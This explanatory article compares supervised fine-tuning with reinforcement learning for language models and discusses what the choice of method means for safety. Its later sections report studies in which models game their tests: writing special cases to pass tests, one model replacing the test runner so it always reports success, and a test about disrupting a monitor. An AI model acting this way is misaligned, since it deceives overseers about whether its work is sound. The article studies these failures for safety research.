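Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, compared reinforcement learning with SFT while matching the amount of data. Their reinforcement learning method, GRPO, sampled eight answers per mathematics problem, while a typical SFT dataset has one. GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on twelve tests outside mathematics from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one right answer per problem did worse. SFT came close to GRPO's average when it trained on as many right answers as GRPO had found, about 39,000. It matched GRPO when it also imitated about 98,000 wrong answers, possibly because many of them contain correct intermediate steps.

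Answers from the model already trained with reinforcement learning also worked better than those from the larger Qwen3-14B. Training on a large dataset with 90% of its answers from the first model and 10% from Qwen3-14B gave better results outside mathematics than reinforcement learning itself. Hou and colleagues suggest that larger datasets help because they include more of the rare solution methods. Their result separates the effect of the final loss from the effect of the data. But most of the best data existed only because someone had already run reinforcement learning, so the result does not show that a developer could skip the search that produced it.

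Some of the score differences on these tests may not reflect differences in reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, the original model scored 9.2, the reinforcement learning model 45.7, and the model trained on single answers from Qwen3-14B 1.1. Guessing would score higher than 1.1, so this last model probably failed to give answers in a form that could be scored.

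Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue that comparing SFT with reinforcement learning is meaningless unless one states where the demonstrations came from. The replies to Chu and colleagues support this. The original result holds for narrow demonstrations with fixed prompts, and better data removes much or all of the gap. Reinforcement learning still has the advantage of generating suitable data as it trains, whereas SFT needs someone to supply it.

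### Learning with 13 parameters

A difference also appears when the model has very little room to change. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, shrank the adapters used in LoRA until they contained only a handful of trainable numbers. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes each weight matrix W to

W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ.

U, Σ and V come from a decomposition of W into its strongest directions, and the P matrices are random. All of these stay fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to v_u, which many layers can share.

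With only 13 trained parameters, GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on school arithmetic problems from 76% to 91%, while SFT raised it to 83%. With 120 parameters, GRPO reached 95% and SFT reached 84%. SFT needed updates 100 to 1,000 times as large to match GRPO's performance.

The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, far too little to store solutions to the 7,500 training problems. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer answers. They argue that SFT has difficulty because it has to fit everything in a demonstration, including the wording and formatting as well as the solution. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per answer, but over many samples, the effects of features unrelated to success cancel out.

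The size of the gain depends partly on the test. In a separate evaluation in the paper, the model already scored 88.2% on the arithmetic problems before training, and training 13 parameters with GRPO raised this to 91.8%. The improvement was clearer on harder problems, and the average over six mathematics tests rose from 40.3 to 50.1, compared with 55.2 when GRPO trained all 7.6 billion parameters. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to perform equally well, and Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. They tested only mathematics.

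The experiment varies the number of parameters carefully, but SFT and GRPO differ both in who wrote the answers and in whether they use a reward. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that SFT might behave differently on the model's own outputs. Running SFT with the same 13 parameters on correct answers freshly sampled from the model would separate the effects of these two differences. Since the first update of this kind of SFT follows the policy gradient, it might need no more parameters than GRPO.

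## What the methods share and where they differ

Most experiments that compare SFT with reinforcement learning simultaneously change who writes the training answers, what kind of feedback those answers get and which loss the trainer minimises. People have defined reinforcement learning by each of these differences, and also by credit assignment, exploration or the behaviour that training eventually settles on. Under all of these definitions, SFT on human demonstrations is supervised learning, but the classification of most other methods depends on the definition.

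### The loss and the kind of feedback

The same update can often be written as either supervised learning or reinforcement learning, which limits the simplest rule for separating them. Under that rule, a method is supervised if it minimises a likelihood, classification or regression loss, and it is reinforcement learning if it follows a policy gradient. In *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the exact-match rewriting behind DFT to treat SFT as a special case of reinforcement learning. They conclude that most post-training has a single objective, reward minus a KL penalty. NFT's derivation runs the other way, from a likelihood loss to GRPO's update.

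The rule also misclassifies Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method. Q-learning estimates Q(s, a), the total reward that will follow action a in state s if every later choice is the best available. It trains by ordinary regression towards r + max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the highest estimate in the next state s′. The policy takes the action with the highest estimate, so there is no policy gradient.

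Textbooks on reinforcement learning traditionally distinguish it from supervised learning by the kind of feedback instead. Evaluative feedback scores the output the model produced, while instructive feedback gives a right output regardless of what the model produced. In the example where A is wrong and B and C are right, a reward of 0 for A doesn't identify a right answer, but a demonstration of B does. How much this matters depends on the number of possible outputs. For a yes-or-no question, learning that "yes" was wrong reveals the right answer, so both kinds of feedback carry the same information. For a hundred-token answer, ruling out one of 10^470 possible answers reveals almost nothing about which of the others are right.

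Developers can also turn right answers into scores and train the model on those scores. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, 2024) describes adversarial imitation, which uses only demonstrations as data. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the demonstrations from the model's outputs, and the model gets a higher reward the more its output looks like a demonstration. If experts write B 60% of the time and the model writes it 30% of the time, an ideal discriminator gives B a probability D of two-thirds of being a demonstration. The reward is log(D/(1 − D)), which here is log 2. Repeating this process minimises the reverse KL to the experts' distribution, whereas SFT on the same demonstrations minimises the forward KL.

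### Who writes the outputs

Research on language models usually separates supervised learning from reinforcement learning by the source of the outputs used in training. Jiang and colleagues write that SFT trains on answers from experts, while reinforcement learning updates the model from its own generations. Zhao and colleagues make this the main division of their survey and treat the type of feedback as secondary. They then ask what each training stage does to the model's behaviour. A stage may make useful behaviour reachable that the model would almost never produce, change the probabilities of behaviour it already produces, or carry behaviour over from one stage or model to another. They describe their classifications as the dominant reading within one framework, not as fixed labels.

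A practical argument also supports this line. *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, an essay by the AI researcher Jason Wei, recommends imitation mainly for getting the pass rate above zero. After that, a model should learn from its own attempts, because its strengths differ from people's.

Training on the model's own outputs can't be the whole definition of reinforcement learning, though. SFT on a model's own unfiltered samples has an average gradient of E[∇log π], which is zero, so something has to judge or correct the samples. In on-policy distillation, a teacher corrects them token by token, so a rule based only on which model generated the text would put distillation in the same class as GRPO. That rule would also exclude offline reinforcement learning, an established field whose methods train on fixed records of other policies' actions and rewards.

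Sun separates online from offline learning in another way, by whether the learner has access to the environment's dynamics, meaning how actions change the state. Online learning in this sense doesn't require access to new rewards. For text, the dynamics are trivial, because the next state is the old text plus one token. Sun therefore treats RLHF on a fixed set of human comparisons as online imitation learning that begins by inferring a reward. An agent that books flights can't work out its next state by itself, because that state depends on how the airline's website responds.

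### The 2023 exchange over FeedME

In January 2023 Paul Christiano, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI, defended that research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Some commenters compared text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 to judge how much RLHF had improved OpenAI's models. That comparison depended on whether FeedME, the filtered SFT used to train text-davinci-002, counted as RLHF. One commenter pointed out that some people used the term only for PPO against a reward model, while others used it for any reinforcement learning technique with human scores, which would include FeedME.

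Another commenter found this odd, because SFT has no credit assignment over time and so does not train a model to aim for high-reward states. The proposer of the broad usage replied that SFT on expert demonstrations was not reinforcement learning, but that repeatedly sampling, scoring and imitating the best samples was. The proposer compared this loop to the online decision transformer, which people usually class as reinforcement learning. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, a post about that method, also contrasts it with "other RL approaches".

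The objector then named two central features of reinforcement learning. The first is that a reward should make the model more likely to reach a good state by any route, not only the one it took. The second is that small differences in reward can produce large differences in behaviour, because training converges on the policy with the highest expected reward. Q-learning has both features. REINFORCE assigns credit poorly but converges, and the objector called it "like 75% RL".

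Whether repeated filtering converges in this way depends on how people rate the samples. Suppose A, B and C have rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 1 and starting probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If raters keep everything that scores at least 0.5, a model that fits the kept samples exactly gives B a probability of 0.6 and C 0.4. Further rounds change nothing, and the expected reward stays at 0.7. The objector thought this was closer to DAgger, which people do not call reinforcement learning. If raters instead keep each answer with a probability equal to its reward, every round is a step of reward-weighted regression, and C's probability approaches 1. OpenAI kept samples rated 7 out of 7, so repeating FeedME would have favoured the best answers only if they were more likely to get a 7 than answers that were merely good.

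The objector proposed tracking three traits separately rather than arguing over which combination of features counts as reinforcement learning. The traits were "online", "state-wise credit assignment" and "converges to sharp optimum". The objector still thought that anything with state-wise credit assignment was definitely reinforcement learning.

### Finding a path that nobody has tried

The proposer doubted that Q-learning differed from REINFORCE in this respect. If a model has only ever reached a good state from one place, neither method has any information about reaching it from another. The objector answered with a slightly larger example, in which s3 has a high reward, s4 a medium one and s5 a low one. With rewards of 10, 5 and 1, the model has seen three trajectories:

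| Trajectory | Reward |
|---|---|
| s2 → s3 | 10 |
| s1 → s4 | 5 |
| s1 → s2 → s5 | 1 |

In s2, Q-learning values the move to s3 at 10 and the move to s5 at 1. Moving from s1 to s2 is therefore worth 10, the value of the best move from s2, while moving from s1 to s4 is worth 5. Starting from s1, the policy goes to s2 and then s3, a path that is not in the data.

REINFORCE credits each action with the reward that followed it in that trajectory. From s1, going to s4 earned 5 and going to s2 earned 1, so the update favours s4. SFT on the better of these two trajectories also favours s4. With either method, the model learns what to do in s2 from the trajectory from s2 to s3, but it benefits only if it visits s2 again. If it still moves from s1 to s2 in 30% of attempts, and then chooses s3 80% of the time, about one attempt in four will follow the best path. Moving to s2 will then earn 8.2 on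 average, and REINFORCE will begin to favour that move.

The proposer accepted this example, but the objector was unsure how much it meant in complex environments. Q-learning succeeds here by looking one step ahead, which may not scale, and some critics would not find the path. A critic that averages past outcomes would value s2 at 5.5, barely more than s4. If s5 had a reward of −1, the average would be 4.5, and the critic would rank s4 higher. The objector also wondered whether the trait was just the ability to learn from offline data.

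The example applies even less directly to text, where the state is everything written so far and only one sequence of tokens leads to it. If all the recorded answers to a prompt start from the beginning, every recorded choice belongs to a complete recorded answer. Q-learning limited to those choices would have nothing to combine, so it would pick the best recorded answer. To do better, the network would have to recognise when two different texts have reached equivalent positions, such as two half-finished proofs that have established the same facts. Recognising equivalent positions may be more useful for agents, because different commands can leave a computer in the same condition.

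### Whether RLHF itself qualifies

Panchenko (2024), in *RLHF without RL*, argues that even RLHF with PPO is not online reinforcement learning. The reward applies to a finished answer, so the model in effect makes one decision per prompt, which researchers call a contextual bandit problem. Training also has no outside environment to supply new information about what people prefer, because the model writes the samples and a reward model fitted to existing comparisons scores them. Panchenko adds that environments barely appear in popular RLHF software, although standard reinforcement learning software is built around them. On this view, it is unsurprising that DPO can replace PPO with supervised learning.

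The bandit argument is weak, because Panchenko concedes that a bandit is reinforcement learning with a single step and an immediate reward. In REINFORCE with one reward at the end, treating an answer as one action or as one action per token gives the same gradient, because the answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. The updates differ only if the trainer assigns credit to individual tokens, as PPO does with its value model.

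The argument about information is stronger, and Swamy and colleagues began from the same puzzle. But online DPO's advantage in their experiments shows that methods with equal information can produce different models. Under this argument, the label also depends on where the reward comes from. The same GRPO program would count as online reinforcement learning when a test suite scores new code, but not when a fixed reward model scores new essays. Panchenko accepts a version of this and expects reinforcement learning to remain useful where a real environment supplies information, as in tool use and robotics.

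One contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Don't you think RLHF solves outer alignment* saw no principled distinction between RLHF and other standard reinforcement learning set-ups. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing an objective that captures what people want, and the contributor argued that RLHF inherits this problem rather than solving it.

### The methods side by side

The table below compares the main methods on six criteria. The "End point" column shows where each method ends up if the averages are exact, the network is flexible enough and training runs to completion.

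| Method | Loss or update | Feedback | Source of outputs | Credit goes to | End point | Searches by trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on demonstrations | Likelihood | Right answers | Other people or models | Every token | The data's own mixture | No |
| DFT | Weighted likelihood | Right answers | Other people or models | Mostly likely tokens | The most common demonstrated tokens | No |
| Filtered SFT, one round | Likelihood | Scores | The model, once | Whole output | The first batch's successes | Once |
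| Filtered SFT, repeated | Likelihood | Scores | The model | Whole output | Any mixture above the threshold | Yes |
| Reward-weighted regression, repeated | Weighted likelihood | Scores | The model | Whole output | Highest expected reward | Yes |
| Decision transformer | Likelihood | Scores, as an input | Fixed records | Each action, by later rewards | The requested return | No |
| DPO | Classification | Comparisons | Fixed pairs | Whole output | The KL-penalised optimum | No |
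| PPO with a KL penalty | Policy gradient | Scores | The model | Each token, by a value model | The KL-penalised optimum | Yes |
| GRPO without a penalty | Policy gradient | Scores | The model | Whole output | Highest pass rate | Yes |
| NFT and MaxRL | Likelihood | Scores | The model | Whole output | Highest pass rate | Yes |
| DRaFT | Gradient through the reward | The score's slope | The model | Every pixel and step, by the gradient | Highest reward nearby | Follows the slope |
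| On-policy distillation | Divergence from a teacher | Target probabilities | The model | Each token, by the teacher | The teacher | No |
| Q-learning | Regression | Scores | Any policy | Each state and action | Highest expected reward | Yes, unless offline |

DRaFT falls between learning from scores and learning from correct answers, because the reward's gradient shows how to improve an image without giving the correct one. It also samples new images at every step without learning by trial and error, since it does not compare the scores of different attempts.

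DPO learns from judgements of fixed answers, while on-policy distillation learns from corrections to the model's own answers. Classified by type of feedback, DPO would count as reinforcement learning and distillation as supervised learning. Classified by who wrote the answers, the labels would be reversed. Online DPO is even harder to classify because it applies DPO's classification loss to new answers from the model.

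The first step of a round of filtered SFT can follow the policy gradient, but the round can still end far from the highest reward. In Russo's example of two actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, one exact round raises the share of the better action only from 50% to 50.5%. The share reaches 55% after 10 rounds and 88% after 100. Every round uses the same loss and feedback, so the further improvement comes only from repeating the round.

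No single column matches how people ordinarily use the terms. A definition of reinforcement learning based on the loss would exclude Q-learning, and one based on the model's own data would exclude offline reinforcement learning. Requiring credit for single steps would exclude REINFORCE and GRPO. Requiring convergence to the highest reward would exclude RLHF with a KL penalty, which is designed not to reach it, and requiring exploration would again exclude offline methods.

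The kind of feedback comes closest to separating reinforcement learning from supervised learning. It puts SFT on demonstrations on one side and PPO, GRPO and Q-learning on the other, but it also counts DPO, the decision transformer and a single round of filtered SFT as reinforcement learning. Requiring the model to also produce new outputs throughout training excludes those three, along with offline Q-learning. The methods that remain are PPO, GRPO, NFT, MaxRL, DRaFT, online Q-learning, and the repeated forms of filtered SFT and reward-weighted regression. Together, the two criteria are a reasonable definition of online reinforcement learning, though offline reinforcement learning then needs a separate one. They also fit the experiments on forgetting, in which fresh answers made more difference than negative examples or a KL penalty.

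Another option is to define reinforcement learning as the problem of maximising the reward for a model's behaviour, by any technique. This definition covers DRaFT. But it could also cover ordinary SFT, since an exact match with a demonstration can serve as a reward, and readers could then infer little from the label about how a model was trained.

### A definition by degrees

The objector's "75%" treats reinforcement learning as a matter of degree, which fits several of the criteria. In Russo's example, imitation does not turn into reward maximisation at any particular round. The freshness of the data also varies by degree, from new samples at every update, to batches a few updates old, to a dataset collected once. A definition by degrees avoids an arbitrary cutoff and lets a method move along the scale when a developer changes one setting.

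However, a single percentage doesn't show which traits a method has. The three methods below each have two of the three traits from the 2023 exchange, but they tend to fail in different ways. GRPO without a penalty is online and converges to the highest pass rate, but it gives every token in an answer the same credit, so it can penalise correct steps in a wrong answer. Offline Q-learning assigns credit state by state and aims for the highest reward, but it collects no new data, so it can overestimate actions missing from its data. PPO with a strong KL penalty is online and has a value model, but it converges to a compromise between maximising reward and staying close to the reference model, so it can leave substantial probability on wrong answers.

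Listing the traits separately preserves this information but makes the description longer. For text-davinci-002, the list would have included which models generated the samples, how people scored them, what cutoff OpenAI used and how many rounds it ran. Those details would have helped outside researchers explain the model's narrow outputs more than deciding whether FeedME counts as reinforcement learning would.

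## Whether the choice of method matters for safety

Some AI safety researchers want developers to use as little reinforcement learning as possible. Others think the data and the score used in training shape a model far more than the algorithm does. Much of the disagreement concerns reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend, such as by editing the tests that check its code.

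### The case against reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning reinforces anything that scores well. Suppose developers want a simulated robot to walk and reward it only for the distance it covers. Training can settle on any motion that covers ground, including one that exploits an error in the physics software to fling the robot forward. Imitating recordings of people walking rules out nearly all of those solutions. The worry is greatest when the reward depends only on the final outcome of a long task, because such a reward puts few limits on how the model gets there. In practice, the model learns nothing from such a reward until it sometimes succeeds, so developers start from a capable model or add intermediate rewards, and both narrow the range of solutions.

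Hubinger and colleagues give a more specific argument in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They treat a pretrained language model as a predictor. Users condition it on some set of circumstances, through a prompt or sometimes fine-tuning, and it predicts what text would follow, such as the paper a careful researcher would write after a year's work. They consider this the safest known way to get human-level or slightly superhuman work from language models, mainly because prediction is a simple goal. A model that already understands the world needs little more to aim at predicting the next token, whereas "satisfy human preferences" takes much more to specify. A deceptive model behaves well in training only to protect some other goal. That goal can be very simple, so the deceptive model's advantage in simplicity is larger when the intended goal is complicated.

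Reinforcement learning could change what kind of system the model is. A predictor trained to be helpful may begin by predicting a helpful character, but training could then keep only the part of the predictor that works out how to achieve goals. The more hopeful possibility is that RLHF only conditions the predictor. Hubinger and colleagues call this the "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" and consider it plausible but uncertain. Even if it is true, a reward for helpfulness may not distinguish between predicting a helpful AI and predicting an AI that pretends to be helpful.

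Conditioning also has problems. The model may predict text by a dangerous AI, and restricting it to predicting people limits it to what some conceivable group of people could do. Hubinger and colleagues expect SFT on outputs selected for high reward, as in FeedME, to be essentially the same as a reinforcement learning update, so they do not base the distinction on the training algorithm.

### How far conditioning limits a model

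Conditioning on a score lets developers ask for a good output instead of the best possible one. A decision transformer used this way behaves like a quantiliser, which samples at random from the top-scoring fraction of a trusted distribution. Suppose one output in a thousand exploits an error in the score and gets the maximum. A quantiliser that samples from the top 5% would produce such an output 2% of the time. Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, if run to completion, would produce only outputs with the maximum score.

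The quantiliser is safer because it limits how much any output's probability can grow, here to 20 times its original value. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has a similar limit. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimum π* multiplies an output's probability by at most e^(1/β). This limit is about 20 when β is 1/3 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. A quantiliser and a strongly penalised reinforcement learning run can therefore offer comparable protection.

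Repeated training removes that protection, because an online decision transformer adds its own outputs to its training data, which shifts what counts as normal behaviour. In the simplest version, each new model learns to reproduce the top 5% of the previous model's outputs. Over three rounds, the exploit's share of outputs then rises from 0.1% to 2%, 40% and 100%. If half of each round's data comes from the original model, the share rises to 1%, 11% and 50%. Supporters of this approach hope that new behaviour will appear gradually enough for people to rate it badly while it is still rare. In this example, people would have only a round or two to notice it.

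Asking for a reward far above any in the data also removes the protection, and Hubinger and colleagues think this could make decision transformers more dangerous than ordinary reinforcement learning.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) identifies a weakness in using a KL penalty to keep a policy close to an imitator of a trusted person. Suppose the person would never take a certain action. Any policy that might take it has an infinite KL divergence from the person's behaviour. But limited examples can't establish that the person would never take the action, so an imitator trained on them might give it a probability of one in a thousand. A policy that always takes the action then has a KL divergence of only log 1,000, or about 6.9, from the imitator, and a large enough reward can outweigh the resulting penalty.

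The paper proposes a pessimistic imitator, which assigns less probability where it is uncertain and asks a person for help instead. It proves that any policy within a given KL distance of this imitator is also within that distance of the trusted person. However, if the imitator is too pessimistic, no policy will be close enough to be allowed. People may also have to remain available to help.

### The reply that both methods only update a policy

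Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who wrote *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, disputes that reinforcement learning creates models that seek reward. In a policy gradient, the reward only scales the update on each sampled answer, so the model need not represent the reward at all, let alone pursue it. On this view, reward strengthens whatever computations produced the answer, and the question is which computations those were.

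This describes PPO and GRPO well, but it is a poorer fit for systems such as AlphaZero, a game-playing program that searches ahead for moves likely to win. A simple update rule also does little to limit what the trained network computes. Next-token prediction is just as simple, yet it produces models that can plan. One participant in the discussion of Turner's post grants that very long training on outcomes, designed to make a model pursue goals in many situations, would be more dangerous than pretraining.

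Removing reinforcement learning from the last stage of training may also achieve little. Supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of a model trained with reinforcement learning copies that model's behaviour, including any unwanted strategies. If developers who avoid reinforcement learning need a more capable model to do the same work, the extra capability may bring its own risks.

Some participants in these discussions think the important distinction is between online and offline training. As evidence for this, *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2023) reports that on many benchmark datasets, offline reinforcement learning produced safe policies that performed well even when the reward labels were zero everywhere or the negative of the true rewards. These algorithms are pessimistic about actions that the data does not cover, which favors policies that stay in familiar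 situations. For example, if recordings stop whenever a walking robot falls, a policy that stays within the data has to keep the robot upright.

Protection against over-optimisation comes from pessimism about unseen answers together with suitable data, so training offline is not enough by itself. DPO also learns from a fixed dataset, but its loss does not include this pessimism, and it can over-optimise. Staying within the data also prevents a model from discovering better strategies, which is often why developers use reinforcement learning.

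### Reward hacking after supervised training

In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (2025), Ariana Azarbal and colleagues tested whether SFT can teach reward hacking even when the example answers are correct. If it can, good examples are not enough to make imitation safe. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems in which one visible test case was wrong, so an honest solution would fail it. A hack was a solution with a special case written to pass a particular test. The prompt told the model to pass the tests even if that required special-casing, and 28% of its answers were hacks.

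The team sampled ten answers per problem, selected honest ones and used a language model to filter out any remaining hacks. A manual check caught two or three hacks the model had missed, leaving 146 honest examples. SFT on these examples reduced hacking when the team kept the original prompt, which encouraged hacking. But when the team removed that encouragement from the training prompt, SFT on the same answers raised the hacking rate well above its starting level on new problems of the same kind.

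The likely cause is the reasoning that came before the answers. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one was wrong. Some discussed a workaround before the model wrote an honest solution. SFT made all this text more likely, and without the original prompt, nothing else in the example explained the focus on passing tests.

Azarbal and colleagues also trained other models on the same 146 examples. Hacking rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often from the start. But every model hacked more after this training than after training with the original prompt, so a hidden signal that only GPT-4o-mini could pick up cannot explain the whole effect. The team did not train on the answers without the reasoning, which would have been the most direct test of the explanation.

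Turner, who supervised the work, thinks the result supports the view that training reinforces the reasons behind an answer as well as the answer. Reinforcement learning with a perfect answer checker would reinforce the reasoning too. But it normally updates the model under the same prompt that produced the samples, and in this experiment, training under the same prompt lowered hacking. Azarbal and colleagues think the effect is almost certainly not why leading models hack today. Their result shows that SFT on correct answers can cause hacking, but it is weaker evidence about how often reinforcement learning does.

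*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* generates answers with one prompt, then updates the model using a prompt that is more permissive of misbehaviour. This reduced how much models learned to deceive, to write code that passes only the given tests, and to favour known evaluation metrics over sound work. The same scoring rule can therefore lead to different behaviour depending on the prompt used for the update.

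Other teams have trained models directly on examples of reward hacking. Taylor and colleagues' *School of Reward Hacks* (2025) used SFT on simple conversations, many unrelated to computers, in which an assistant games its scoring rule. According to the summary in Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the trained models also hacked in new and more realistic tasks, and some misbehaved in other ways.

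*Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises to high-harm reward hacking* (2025) introduced 8,993 tasks that vary in how harmful the hack is and whether anyone is overseeing the model. SFT on low-harm hacks led to more hacking on high-harm tasks, and the effect was larger in GPT-4.1 than in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini.

The starting model mattered as well. In the same experiments, with no extra fine-tuning, Claude Sonnet 4.0, Gemini 3 Pro and o4-mini hacked successfully on over half of the tasks where hacking meant causing serious harm and evading oversight, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 did so on fewer than 10%. Some of the rates may be low because the models recognised the test.

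### Emergent misalignment under both methods

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that follows training on something narrow. Betley and colleagues described it in 2025, after SFT on insecure code led models to give malicious advice and claim that AI should enslave people. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers then produced it both with SFT on GPT-4o and with reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a reasoning model. Reinforcement learning caused misalignment when the grader rewarded bad answers, but not when it rewarded good ones.

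They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of reward hacking. Its misalignment rate stayed at 0% on their main test, but the test prompts more strongly activated an internal feature that the researchers call a "toxic persona", which they suggest could serve as an early warning.

Yudelson and Ivanov's own experiment found a larger difference between the methods, and SFT was more harmful. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b with reinforcement learning on varied programming tasks with exploitable rewards. Both models learned to hack without first reading about the hacks. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and in some runs it replaced the program that ran the tests with one that always reported success. The hacking carried over to some new environments.

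Broader misalignment barely changed. On Betley and colleagues' questions, the rate of misaligned answers stayed at around 1%, and on six tests of behaviour such as sabotage, both models scored about the same as before training. GPT-OSS hacked less only briefly after being told, partway through training, that hacking was unsafe and unacceptable, and disobeying that instruction did not make it misbehave more widely. Yet both models became misaligned after the kind of SFT Betley and colleagues had used. Yudelson and Ivanov suspect that reinforcement learning taught the models a collection of tricks without changing their general character.

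The SFT data differed from the reinforcement learning tasks in content as well as in who wrote it, so the comparison is not matched. The researchers also acknowledge that their reinforcement learning may have been too weak or too focused on software. Anthropic had found strong emergent misalignment after reinforcement learning on its own programming environments, but the UK's AI Security Institute found it inconsistently in a later reproduction. A commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post knew of several unpublished failed attempts, so the published results may exaggerate how reliably reinforcement learning causes emergent misalignment.

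In both the Anthropic and the AI Security Institute studies, many of the models had first trained on synthetic documents describing the hacks. This supervised stage can complicate the results. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), training on synthetic documents raised a model's score on one misalignment test, about disrupting a monitoring system, from near 0 to about 0.9 before any reinforcement learning. Without that test, its average score was close to that of a model that had not trained on the documents. Models that learned to hack during reinforcement learning still scored as more misaligned than those that did not, so reinforcement learning also contributed.

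Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, matched the conditions more closely. They first made a teacher misaligned with SFT on harmful answers of one type, such as medical advice. A student that started from the original, well-behaved model then learned from this teacher in one of three ways:

- SFT on the teacher's answers.
- Off-policy distillation, in which the student matches the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token in the teacher's answers.
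- On-policy distillation on the student's own answers.

All three methods used the same harmless prompts and number of training steps, with separately tuned learning rates. In the first two, a language model removed any harmful answers before training. The table shows how often a Llama-3.1-8B student gave coherent but misaligned answers afterwards. The original model did so 6.7% of the time, and the teachers 83.3%.

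| Training | General prompts | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Off-policy distillation | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |

With general prompts, SFT transferred the least misalignment, though still a great deal. With mathematics problems, SFT and on-policy distillation were about equal. Changing the prompts made a larger difference than changing the method, even though there were 7,500 mathematics problems and only 1,200 general prompts. The teacher mattered most. When Askin and colleagues started from misaligned students and used a well-behaved teacher, all three methods brought the students close to the original model's behaviour.

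Because on-policy distillation is a form of policy gradient, this experiment compares imitation with training a model on its own outputs. But none of the methods rewarded success at a task, so the experiment tests how misalignment passes between models. It does not show how often an outcome reward creates misalignment.

### What carries risk under any label

A flawed score can do harm under any of these methods. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports an experiment that kept the policy-gradient training the same and changed only the checker. The model had to explain which features determined a decision. With an exact checker, 150 training steps raised the true quality of its explanations from 0.731 to an average of 0.871 on new problems. One flawed checker tested whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, but not whether all of them were needed, so the model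 learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features where three were enough. Rewarding only the final outcome gave no learning signal in 137 of the 150 steps, and quality drifted down to 0.714.

Selecting outputs by a flawed score can cause the same problem without any training. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies drawing several answers and keeping the one a reward model scores highest. As the number of answers grew, true quality fell, either from the start or after an initial rise. Noisy labels in the reward model's training data made this worse. Drawing 20 answers can make any particular answer at most 20 times more likely, the same limit as for the quantiliser, whereas DRaFT has no such limit.

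Corrêa and colleagues worry about repeated deployment because more rounds give an error more chances to grow. A single round of filtering can raise the share of a rare exploit only as far as the filter allows, and people can then examine the new model before the next round.

Distance from the starting model is also a useful warning sign, but it does not consistently favour SFT. In the experiments on forgetting, reinforcement learning often moved a model less than SFT on answers from another source did. Staying close to the starting model helps only if that model behaves well, and some of the untuned models in the hacking tests above did not.

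A practical advantage of ordinary SFT is that people can read the whole dataset before training begins, whereas online reinforcement learning and repeated filtering create most of their data during training. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows why watching the training run is a poor substitute. Suppose an automatic checker accepts both B and C. The samples, scores and updates would be the same whether or not C is a hack, so a monitor that relies only on that checker for information about correctness cannot distinguish the two cases, even if the developer logs everything. The share of hacks can grow unnoticed while reward rises. To detect them, developers need a second source of information, such as a person who examines some of the answers.

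Reading the data before training catches only problems that a reader can recognise. In Azarbal and colleagues' experiment, checking the final answers revealed nothing wrong, but checking the reasoning would have revealed many references to the tests. In Askin and colleagues' experiment, even the full text showed little sign of the problem. They repeated on-policy distillation with a filter that, before each update, removed every answer it detected as misaligned, keeping 80–85% of the samples. The student still became as misaligned as it had without the filter.
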